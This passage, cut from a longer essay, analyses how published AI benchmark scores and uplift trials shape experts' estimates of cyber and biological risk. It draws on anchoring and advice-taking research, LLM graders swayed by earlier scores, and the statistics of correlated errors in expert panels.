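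The experts gave written reasons for their estimates. One member of Group A found the fourth task very impressive, "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage", and gave 60%. Another suspected they were overrating the last task because they were weak at Java. Both were reacting partly to how hard the task looked to them. Writing about the last task, an expert in Group B said the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

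The experts disagreed partly because the question left some details open. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. The researchers noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions.

It isn't clear whether the discussions created the split or only exposed it. The researchers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, but they don't report assigning people at random. Group A's first estimates on the second task were already higher, but by then each group had discussed the first task.

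### What changed between the first and second estimates

The seven experts in the raw table gave 29 pairs of estimates, one before each discussion and one after. The estimate stayed the same in 10 pairs, moved by three points or less in 12, and moved by five points or more in 7.

The largest change was on the easiest task, where one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. The table doesn't include a reason, but some experts had interpreted the question differently, especially on the early tasks. This expert was probably correcting a misreading rather than changing their opinion about AI.

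Other changes look more like experts following their group. On the fourth task, an expert who had said 40% saw that two colleagues had said 55% and 60%, and raised the estimate to 55%. The two members of Group B who stayed to the end finished with identical answers on four of the five tasks. The estimates converged even though the workshop followed a procedure in which discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, not to reach a consensus.

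The experts had already read the task description when they gave their first estimate, and the new information they received before their second was their colleagues' views. The change between the two estimates therefore doesn't measure the effect of the test result. The researchers also supplied the 25% figure for criminals without AI, so the experts didn't estimate it themselves. That figure may have anchored several of Group B's estimates for the easier tasks, such as 25.1% and 25.5%, which are very close to it.

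The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates. Every expert saw them from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Rising estimates also make sense for this question, since a model that can solve a harder task can usually solve the easier ones too. But the experts don't seem to have raised their estimates automatically. In the raw table, two of the five who finished gave a lower final estimate for the third task than for the second. One of them explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, and that solving it wouldn't mean the model could do other, more useful things. A fairer test would show different experts the tasks in different orders.

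### A longer study of ransomware

SaferAI followed the pilot with a study that required much more from each expert. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They used a Delphi procedure, in which experts give estimates separately, learn what the others said, and then answer again. The experts worked in their own time and met online between the two rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

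The study covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert estimated ten quantities for each of five benchmark tasks, or 50 per round. These quantities included the number of attackers, their chance of success at various steps and the damage done. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Some tasks came from Cybench and others from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

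The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement about the first two also grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. It's also plausible that nobody knows how many more criminals would take up hacking if a model could solve the hardest tasks. A hacking score provides almost no information about that number, which affects the total risk as directly as the success rate does.

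The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts took very little account of being outliers. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because an outlier could be right and the rest of the group wrong.

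Some answers suggest that experts did not always use all the information they were given. One expert apparently ignored the supplied baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as though the model's abilities made no difference. Even conscientious people may lose track when they have 50 estimates to make.

Murray and colleagues then had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts and answer the same questions. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell when a task got harder. The researchers suggest that showing people all the tasks at once may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates, as the fixed order may have done in the pilot. The human experts also estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did,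 sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Such studies are hard to enlarge. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered specialists in the relevant field the most valid source of risk estimates, but a scarce one. They suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute. FRI has surveyed both groups.

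### What experts said a virology score would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Several other capabilities had a similar effect, and the forecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

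Most participants didn't expect an AI to reach that level until after 2030. According to TIME, FRI collected their answers between December 2024 and February 2025. In April 2025, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts now put the risk at 1.5%. TIME's headline came close, announcing that experts predicted today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. What the experts had actually given was a conditional estimate, made when most of them thought the condition was years away. The logic behind the conclusion is sound as far as it goes. If p is the chance an expert gives that the AI will pass, then

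current risk estimate = p × (risk if it passes) + (1 − p) × (risk if it doesn't)

Suppose an expert thinks p is 10% and shares the two median risk estimates, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the AI passes. The risk if it doesn't pass must then be about 0.17%. When the expert learns that the AI has passed, p becomes 1 and the expert's overall estimate should rise to 1.5%. An expert with those two median estimates can't consistently think p is above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That limit fits the late dates most participants gave.

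But the jump is right only if the expert learns nothing else. If an AI passes a test five years early, AI may have advanced faster than expected. The test may also have been easier for an AI than it looked, or have measured less of what a bioterrorist needs, and an expert who concludes this would be right to give an estimate well below 1.5%. Estimates also depend on safeguards. In another of the survey's scenarios, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

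FRI told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again, and that the work would take months. It doesn't appear to have published the results. Without them, the 1.5% shows only what experts thought a score would mean, and it is unknown how many of them changed their minds when the score came out.

### Asking again after the Active Site trial

FRI did ask people twice about a different result. In mid-2025, Active Site, which evaluates AI-driven biology, ran an uplift study that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, some without their usual biological safeguards. The novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but very little instruction. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group.

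If the two groups were about equal in size, that is five people against four. A rough calculation on that assumption gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 13% for the AI group's true success rate. The true ratio between the groups could be from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence that few novices would succeed with the models of the time, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their chances.

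Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group, so most of them expected AI to help much more than it did. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The differences between the three kinds of respondent were not statistically significant, so the virologists' poor result is only weak evidence against the view that specialists give the most valid estimates.

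The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. FRI's earlier panel had given the same figure, although the new survey took place after SecureBio had shown that o3 matched the virologists. If experts in general had changed their estimates as the earlier panel said it would, the new median should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two panels were different samples, the second question also counted economic damage, and Anthropic had meanwhile introduced extra biological safeguards for a new model. But it gives some reason not to treat a conditional estimate as a forecast of what experts will later believe.

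Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but only 40% did.

The direction of the change is fairly clear. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, almost three times as many lowered them as raised them. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if each person were equally likely to go either way and decided independently, but independence is doubtful because they had also seen each other's forecasts. The size of the change is less certain. The post gives the original median for all 77 respondents as 0.3% in the main text but 0.2% in a footnote, and the reported fall is no larger than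 that discrepancy.

Surprise at the result may not fully explain the revisions. FRI looked separately at the 15 respondents whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate. The result should have surprised them least, yet 6 of the 15 (again 40%) lowered their risk estimates, and the group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. With so few people, this could easily be chance. Even the best predictors may also have expected somewhat more from AI than the trial found, or something other than the result may have lowered estimates.

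### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% may look small given that the result was less than a fifth of what the median respondent had predicted, but whether it was too small depends on how much novices' laboratory skill affects the risk of an epidemic. An outbreak can also start with an accident in a professional laboratory, and the trial has no bearing on that risk.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine that Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, with the internet-only group still at 5%, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. The estimated risk therefore roughly doubled when the AI group's success rate rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%.

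Respondents also thought success in the trial was closely tied to the ability to make an influenza virus from start to finish. After seeing the real result, they cut their forecasts of that ability by notably more than their forecasts of outbreak risk. People who understood the inference gap would be expected to respond this way, because the result was most informative about tasks like those in the trial, less informative about making a dangerous virus, and least informative about whether anyone would make one and start an epidemic.

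In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) breaks the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups into six quantities: the number of people of various kinds, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would catch, the share who would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. An uplift study helps estimate the share who could make a virus, but most of the other numbers have to come from case studies and judgement.

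Suppose a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could also help plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from this kind of attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of people who could carry one out would rise about elevenfold, but the risk only about sevenfold, because he assumes that most of the newly capable people would be less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, even though the calculation takes the trial's result as given.

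Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. These are close to his, but the agreement is weaker support if they had seen his figures before answering.

The two FRI surveys also show that experts can misjudge AI capabilities in opposite directions. The first panel expected that AI wouldn't match top virologists at written troubleshooting until after 2030, but it took only a few months. The second panel expected the models of mid-2025 to help novices with laboratory work far more than they did. Its members may have heard about AI's strong results on written tests and assumed that the skill would carry over to the laboratory, though FRI's survey wasn't designed to test this explanation. If so, the inference gap affected their estimates of what novices could do with AI, before they considered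 what terrorists might do.

### Why the narrower range can't be credited to the trial alone

The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues think the estimates converged because the forecasters had seen both the trial's result and each other's predictions.

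Respondents who learn that everybody else said about 0.3% have a reason to move towards 0.3%, whatever a trial found, so a change in their estimates may not be due to the trial. SaferAI's pilot shows that estimates can converge without any new test result. On the easiest puzzle, the experts' first answers ranged from 25% to 75%, and after five minutes' discussion they ranged from 25.5% to 30%. One expert's probable misreading explains some of that change, but without that expert the range still shrank from 10 percentage points to 3.5.

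In three months, the respondents could also have read about new models, new safeguards or other research. Twelve of the original 77 didn't answer again, and if they held unusual views, their absence would also have changed the range of answers. Some people with extreme first answers might have given milder ones the second time even if nothing had happened. FRI had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the trial's result, so it couldn't separate these effects.

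None of the SaferAI or FRI studies randomly assigned which experts saw a score, so they can't show how much a published score changes an expert's estimate of risk, or whether the change is the right size. FRI could have learned more by randomly dividing its respondents into four groups after the first survey. One group would see the trial's result, one the other respondents' forecasts, one both and one neither. The last group would show how much estimates change between surveys anyway. But 65 people answered the second survey, so each group would have had about 16 members, which is probably too few to detect a fall from 0.3% to 0.2%.

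## Anchoring on a number seen first

The 25% baseline that SaferAI gave its experts may have anchored some of them, pulling their estimates closer to 25% than the information in the baseline justified. Psychologists have studied anchoring since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently tested for it in professionals who receive a figure from an AI system.

### The wheel-of-fortune experiment

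The best-known demonstration of anchoring is from 1974. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes how the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below that number, and then estimated the share. Those who saw 10 typically said 25%, and those who saw 65 typically said 45%, even though they had no reason to think the number on the wheel was related to the answer.

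Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon. Other psychologists think that someone asked whether the answer is 65% thinks of reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when making their own estimate. People may also be reluctant to make an adjustment that feels extreme. These causes could all contribute, and they may need different remedies. More time should help people who stop adjusting too soon, but may do little for people who have only thought of reasons on one side.

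Anchoring can also be a sensible shortcut. Collins gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusting. Adjusting takes effort, and at some point a slightly better answer isn't worth the extra effort.

### Telling anchoring from learning

A published score contains information, so an expert should usually move towards it. There are two ways to find out whether they have moved too far. Researchers can use a number that contains no information, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and then any movement towards it is an error. Or they can measure how much weight people give to an informative number and compare it with the weight its precision warrants. The usual measure is

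weight on the number = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (number seen − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the number, and 1 means that they adopted it.

In the Claude Opus 4.5 example, METR's score deserved a weight of about 0.45 on a log scale, which moved the expert's estimate from 2 hours to 3. An expert who moved to 4 hours would have given the score a weight of about 0.79, which looks like anchoring. But if the score is noisier than METR's interval implies, even 3 hours is too far, so this test requires knowing how precise the expert's initial estimate and METR's score are.

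Collins criticises an experiment that skipped this step. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict which students would pass a class, with help from an AI system. They told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time and chose practice questions to match, but in the main test it was right only about 60% of the time. Workers with the AI did much better than unaided workers when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers attributed the worse results to anchoring bias, but Collins objects that the workers were reasonably acting on what they had been told. Similarly, an expert who trusts a careful score that later turns out to be flawed has made a mistake, but hasn't necessarily been anchored.

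### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a routine task on which pathologists often disagree. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the same images, but also saw an AI system's estimate and which cells it had identified. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

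The researchers treated each final estimate as a weighted average, and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 30%. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate.

The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Experts gave its figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one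 in 38. Even so, the average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate as a moderate anchoring effect, but that weight is not obviously too high. Two equally precise estimates with unrelated errors each deserve a weight of one half, and here the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. The weight of 0.30 on worse advice is more worrying, but the experts couldn't know for certain which advice was worse. They should have ignored it only where the image gave them good reason to.

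A bigger problem is that no group repeated the task without the AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. If a pathologist's first estimate was unusually bad, a fresh look at the image would probably bring them closer to the truth, and so closer to any AI estimate that was near the truth. They would seem to have followed the AI even if they had never seen its estimate. In the extreme case, where the AI and the first estimates are equally accurate and nobody repeats their own errors, the researchers' method would give the first estimate and the AI's a weight of about one half each, even if the AI had no influence.

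Pathologists probably repeat some of their errors on the same image, which would make this false effect smaller. But the false effect could explain part of the difference between good and bad advice. It could also explain part of the effect of time pressure, since the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown. The experts' accuracy improved, which is good reason to think the AI influenced them, but the 0.44 can't be taken as the size of that influence.

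### Judges, doctors and useless numbers

Experiments with random numbers avoid the problem of deciding how much weight the number deserved. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards irrelevant numbers. In one version, the participants produced the number themselves by rolling two dice. They could hardly have thought the roll was relevant to the crime, so this is much clearer evidence of anchoring in experts than the pathology experiment.

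Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) note in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that researchers have found anchoring in sentencing, negotiation, financial markets and property valuation. They add that it persists even when people are experts, know about the effect or have incentives to be accurate. A warning in a model report not to give a number too much weight may therefore make little difference.

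Doctors also take considerable notice of algorithms. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners assessing patients' risk of cancer gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.54, according to Rosbach and colleagues. As with the pathologists, this shows influence but doesn't establish bias, because the advice contained information.

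People also shift their estimates towards advice they have been told is useless. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found this in four experiments, reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, even after allowing for participants who used the advice on purpose. Their participants' position is closer to that of an expert who reads a score, decides that the test was badly designed, and then makes an estimate with the number still in mind.

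Some people accept a figure because disagreeing is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check what they believed were AI-extracted figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. These were laypeople doing a tedious job, but an outside expert has a similar choice, since accepting a developer's figure is easy and challenging it may take weeks of testing.

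### Before or after one's own judgement

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who received advice before forming an opinion with people who made their own estimate first and could then revise it. In two of the experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph.

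In the first, with 605 participants, the advice was the median guess from a separate group, which is usually a good estimate. People who saw it before the photograph trusted it less and tended to choose a number slightly above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect. It can occur together with anchoring, though the two seem contradictory, because people may start from the advice and then adjust away from it when they should have kept it.

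In the second experiment, with 1,232 participants, some received extreme advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw this advice before making an estimate stayed too close to it. People who made their own estimate first were more accurate overall, because they followed the extreme advice less and didn't adjust away from the good advice. But both groups did better than people who received no advice.

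Anchoring may also depend on whether people see a number before or after the other evidence. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, gave 289 people questions such as the length of the Mississippi, together with background information and a number that was clearly too high or too low. Anchoring was stronger when the number came before the background information than after it. However, the effect size they report doesn't match their own averages, which imply an effect about 50% larger. The result is plausible but needs replication. If it holds for experts, a model report that opens with its risk rating would anchor readers more than one that opens with the evidence.

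An estimate-first procedure can anchor experts to their own first estimates. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already hold an opinion weigh other people's opinions in a biased way. Someone with no opinion yet may combine several outside estimates more fairly, weighting them roughly equally.

People who mention their own number when asking for advice can also anchor the adviser. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that these people benefit less from averaging their number with the adviser's, because the two then share some of the same errors. A developer that sends a reviewer its own risk rating when asking for a second opinion may lose part of the benefit in the same way.

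### When people give advice too little weight

Most research on advice has found that people give it too little weight rather than too much. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the adviser seemed to be of low quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the adviser seemed to be of high quality. People should usually move about halfway towards an adviser who is about as accurate as they are and whose errors are independent of theirs.

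People discount advice even when they know how good the adviser is. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how accurate both they and the adviser were. Participants gave better advisers more weight but still favoured their own judgement, and missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes this discounting to people's confidence in their first judgement combined with low trust in the advice.

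The same people can overrate bad advice and underrate good advice, because the weight they give advice varies less than its quality does. They move towards a worthless number when they should ignore it, and may give a far better informed person's number only about half the weight when it should get nearly all. In these experiments, people mostly gave too little weight to decent advice after committing to their own estimate. They gave too much weight to extreme or irrelevant numbers, especially if they saw them first.

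Experts may respond differently to a score depending on whether they see it as an opinion or a measurement. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people consistently give too little weight to other people's opinions, but that studies of how they use new evidence in general find they sometimes give it too much weight and sometimes too little. By that logic, an expert might discount a developer's "very low" risk rating as the company's opinion but accept its benchmark results as fact, even though the same company produced both.

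Advice can also make people too confident, even when it improves their best guess. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) separates how people revise a single estimate from how they revise the range of values they consider likely, and examines when advice makes overconfidence worse. In the pathology experiment, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI, but accuracy rose too, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Still, an expert who sees a published score that matches their own estimate may narrow their range too much, particularly if both rely on the same assumptions.

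### AI models as graders

Some reviewers now use AI models to help them assess long documents, and an earlier score can influence these models too. In an experiment published in August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models mark 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a model received only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it was also told that the same text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a particular score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

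Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw an earlier score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for one version of Llama, an open model from Meta, to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. As a result, the share of answers that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points, and the share that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed fell by 14.

It is less clear that this was anchoring. The researchers didn't tell the models that the scores were random, and a grader who hears that a text failed last time has some reason to look for faults. The judges who threw dice knew where their numbers came from. The size of the earlier score also didn't always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average mark fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have responded to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. On a summary,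 by contrast, its mark rose by about 0.27 for each extra point on the earlier score, which is much more like ordinary anchoring.

Instructions to ignore the score had mixed results. On that summary, GPT-4.1's mark dropped by 0.43 points with the normal instructions, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. In a second test, GPT-4.1 classified messages that people had already labelled, and sometimes saw a wrong label from an earlier classifier. When the earlier classifier had been wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 22% of the time without seeing the earlier label and 11% with it. When the earlier classifier had been right, showing GPT-4.1 a false label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but a warning removed that loss.

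All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But when reviewers give an AI model a full model report and ask how dangerous the system is, they also give it the developer's rating. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier scores where possible, because no instruction they tried worked reliably.

### What carries over to AI risk

Most of these experiments asked questions that had a right answer. Researchers can count tumour cells or look up a person's age, and people who find out how wrong they were can learn whose numbers to trust. An expert who estimates the chance of a catastrophic epidemic will probably never learn whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer, so it is hard for experts to correct a habit of giving scores too much or too little weight. For the same reason, researchers can't work out how much weight a score deserved in an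 estimate of catastrophic risk, although they could for predictions of a model's performance on a later test.

Researchers could still use random numbers to test for anchoring. SaferAI, for example, could have asked its experts to draw a number from a hat, say whether the criminals' chance of success was above or below it, and then estimate that chance. If those who drew 60 gave higher estimates than those who drew 10, that would be anchoring, whatever the true risk. The SaferAI and FRI studies included no such test, so the evidence for anchoring among AI experts comes from studies of judges, doctors and volunteers.

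The typical anchoring experiment uses a number in the same units as the answer. An expert can adjust a prison sentence of nine months to seven, but a score of "12 out of 12" on a simulated network isn't a probability that somebody will attack a hospital. Other forecasters' probabilities, or a supplied baseline such as SaferAI's 25%, are probably more likely to anchor an expert's risk estimate than a raw test score.

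Anchoring is hardest to identify in experts who know little about the subject. They should move their estimates a long way towards a reliable score, because they have little evidence of their own, but they may also be the easiest to anchor. In the pathology experiment, the less experienced participants relied more on the AI. A large change in such an expert's estimate could therefore reflect good judgement, anchoring or both.

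Small changes in an estimate are just as ambiguous. Research on how people use advice suggests that many forecasters would leave their estimates of outbreak risk unchanged after the Active Site trial because they had already committed to a number. But forecasters who thought the trial had little bearing on that risk would have been right to leave their estimates unchanged.

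## Shared errors when many experts read the same score

A published score can make an expert panel's average less accurate even when each expert gives the score exactly the weight it deserves. The arithmetic of averaging can cause this without anchoring or any other mistake.

### Why the average can get worse

Suppose a ministry asks 25 experts how many days a criminal gang would need to break into a hospital's network with a particular AI model's help. Each expert's own estimate is typically off by two days, so its variance is 4. A published test provides another estimate, typically off by one day, so its variance is 1. The errors are all unrelated, and none is systematically high or low.

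If every expert gives the score a weight of w and their own estimate the remaining weight, then

variance of the panel's average = w² × (score variance) + (1 − w)² × (own variance) ÷ N

where N is the number of experts. Dividing by N shrinks only the second term, because the score's error is the same in every answer.

Under the precision rule, each expert should give the score a weight of 0.8, which cuts the variance of each expert's answer from 4 to 0.8. But the variance of the panel's average rises from 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16, with 25 independent estimates to 0.64 + 0.0064, or about 0.65. The ministry's typical error doubles from 0.4 days to 0.8, even though each expert's typical error falls by more than half.

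The ministry would do best to collect the independent estimates and then count the score once, as if it came from a 26th, better-informed expert. This gives the score a weight of about 0.14 and reduces the variance to about 0.14.

| Weight each expert gives the score | Variance of one expert's answer | Variance of the average of 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.14 | 2.99 | 0.14 |
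| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People usually move only 30% to 50% of the way towards advice. If experts did the same with this score, they would give it too little weight to make their own estimates as accurate as possible. But the panel's average would be much more accurate than if each expert gave the score the weight that was best for their own estimate.

A score is more likely to harm the average of a larger panel. If all N experts on a panel follow the precision rule, the score makes their average worse whenever it is less than N − 2 times as precise as one expert's estimate. Here the score is four times as precise, so it harms panels of more than six people and helps smaller panels of fewer than six. For a panel of 25 to benefit, the score would have to be more than 23 times as precise as each expert's estimate.

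These results depend on the experts' own errors being unrelated, an optimistic assumption for people who trained in the same field and read the same papers. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is above about 0.13, reading the score improves the average of the 25 experts' estimates after all. At a correlation of 0.25, the variance of that average is 1.12 without the score and 0.68 with it, as long as the score doesn't share the experts' common error.

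In practice, experts do share errors. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices, and the Active Site trial corrected that error, which surveying more people would not have done. Shared errors like this weaken the argument for protecting experts' independent estimates, because that argument depends on the estimates actually being independent.

### Why agreement after publication is weak confirmation

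The same example shows why agreement among experts can be misleading. Before the experts read the score, their answers typically differ from the panel's average by about two days. Afterwards they differ by about 0.4 days, because each expert's own estimate now makes up only a fifth of their answer.

An analyst who treated the second set of answers as 25 independent opinions would divide 0.4 by the square root of 25 and conclude that the average was typically off by 0.08 days. The typical error is 0.8 days, ten times as large. Together, the 25 answers are about as accurate as 1.2 independent answers of the same quality. Recruiting a thousand more experts would hardly help, because the variance of the average can't fall below the 0.64 that comes from the score.

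In principle, the ministry could work backwards to the experts' original estimates if it knew how much weight they gave the score. Suppose the score was 10 days and the experts' answers averaged 10.4. If everyone gave the score a weight of 0.8, their own estimates averaged 12 days. With a weight of 0.9, that average would be 14, and with 0.7 it would be about 11.3. Nobody knows these weights accurately, and experts may not know their own, so it is much safer to collect their estimates before showing them the score.

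But disagreement becomes more informative after publication. An expert who has read the score and still gives a very different answer probably has strong evidence of their own or a reason to distrust the test. For example, the split in SaferAI's pilot revealed a dispute that a consensus would have hidden.

### When people also want to match each other

The experts described so far care only about being right. In 2002 the economists Morris and Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied what happens when people also gain from matching one another. Their main example was financial markets, where an investor wants to know both what an asset is worth and what other investors will think it is worth.

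In their model, each person receives a private signal with precision β. Everyone also receives the same public signal, with precision α, and knows that everyone else has received it. Each person then chooses a number and loses points for its distance from the truth and from other people's numbers. The coordination weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much matching others counts compared with being right. One person's gain from matching is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when people's numbers are close to the truth.

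If everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else, then

weight on the public signal = α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

When r is 0, this is the ordinary precision rule. As r rises, the public signal gets more weight than its precision justifies.

The extra weight comes from people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose the public signal is 20, an expert's private signal is 40, and the two are equally precise. Her best estimate of the truth is 30. She expects other experts' private signals to be around 30 too, but they have also seen the 20, so she expects their estimates to average 25. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect each other's estimates to average 22.5. Each further step brings the answer closer to 20, so it is rational for someone who wants to match the others to give the public signal extra weight.

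Morris and Shin measure the harm to society by the average squared distance between people's numbers and the truth:

expected loss = (α + β(1 − r)²) ÷ (α + β(1 − r))²

A more precise private signal always reduces this loss. A more precise public signal increases it if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r is 0.75. If r is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so better public information always helps.

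When r = 0.75 and β = 16, the expected loss is 0.0625 without a public signal. An imprecise public signal with α = 1 raises the loss to 0.08, because people give it a weight of 0.2 when its precision justifies only about 0.06. The loss peaks at about 0.083 when α is 2 and falls back to 0.0625 when α is 8, so in this example a public signal reduces the loss only if α is above 8. At α = 16, where the public signal is as precise as each private one, the loss is 0.0425.

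This measure concerns the errors of individuals, so it can improve while a panel's average gets worse. Morris and Shin also consider an official who cares only about the average, and they get the same formula as in the hospital example. With both precisions at 16, the average of 25 people who never see the public signal has a variance of 0.0025. If they see it and care only about the truth, the variance is about 0.016, and if they also want to match each other with r = 0.75, it is about 0.040. Wanting to match each other makes the problem worse, but most panels would have it even if their members cared only about the truth.

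### Svensson's objection and the reply

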